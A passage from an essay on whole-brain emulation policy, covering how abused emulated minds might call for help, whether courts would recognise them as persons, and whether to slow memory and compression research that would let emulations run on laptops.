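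The emulated mind may be the best informant. If it does paid work, it has to communicate with customers or colleagues, and it could ask for help in any message. The owner could read or delay the messages before they are sent, but this takes effort and makes the worker less useful. A person could memorise a distress phrase before being scanned and register it with the police, but every copy would know the phrase, and if one revealed it, it would become useless to the others.

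An owner can also test copies in private, restart those that complain and put only the obedient ones to work. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody engineers the consent, or when one unusually compliant person can be copied into a large exploited class. A mind that has agreed to its treatment may never ask for help, and others have no way to ask. Sandberg points out in the Gizmodo article that an emulation might have rights and still be unable to express its wishes. An owner who wants to abuse an emulation rather than put it to work can disconnect the computer from the network.

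An emulation's request for help is useful only if somebody believes it, and police would receive many false pleas from ordinary chatbots. Courts also might not accept that an emulation is a person. In a debate with Hanson on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that legal systems would not treat emulations as human, so most would be slaves. Caplan doubts that they would be conscious at all. If most judges agreed with him, they would not treat the abuse of an emulation as a crime. Any of these laws would therefore first require governments to recognise emulations as persons, which they can do long before a mind fits on a laptop.

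### Slowing the research that shrinks minds

The last option is to slow the research that would let emulations run on smaller computers, much as the AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed instead that governments cap the computing power used to train an AI system and lower the cap as algorithms improve. This would not restrict research, but for emulations the cap would eventually have to fall to the level of a home computer.

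Research into cheaper memory and research into compression matter most for whether an emulated mind could run on a laptop. Memory research is easier to control because a few companies make most of the world's memory chips in large factories. If memory got only 6% cheaper a year, a 3-terabyte copy would take about 35 years longer to fit on a laptop, but everyone who buys a computer or phone would pay more as a result. The delay would also achieve little without limits on compression research, since a copy 100 times smaller would fit in the memory of today's best laptop.

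Compression research needs little more than ideas and computers, and AI companies do it for reasons unrelated to emulation. Restricting it means restricting what people publish, which raises free speech objections and is hard to enforce. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and limited its export. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code as books, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into computers. The government relaxed the rules around the end of the decade.

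Keeping minds expensive to run also has drawbacks for the minds themselves and for everyone else. The same reductions in computing power that help a criminal hide one mind would let a licensed operator give many others faster and more comfortable lives. As long as a mind needs a data centre, only governments and large companies can run one, which is a poor outcome for anyone who wants a limit because they fear concentrated power.

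Eckersley and Sandberg think it is probably safer for emulation to arrive sooner, while processors are slow, because its effects would then be more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. Strict licensing of scans would tend to reduce that number.

If the first emulation arrived early, governments would have time to write laws and register files while every mind still needed a large machine. They could have a long time for the full brain model, which on current trends won't fit in a laptop's memory until about 2085. But if the first emulation ran in 2035 and engineers soon distilled it into a trained copy of 3 terabytes, governments would have only about ten years before the copy fitted on the best laptop. If the first emulation came in 2048, as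 Schons thinks possible, a copy of that size would fit as soon as it was made.
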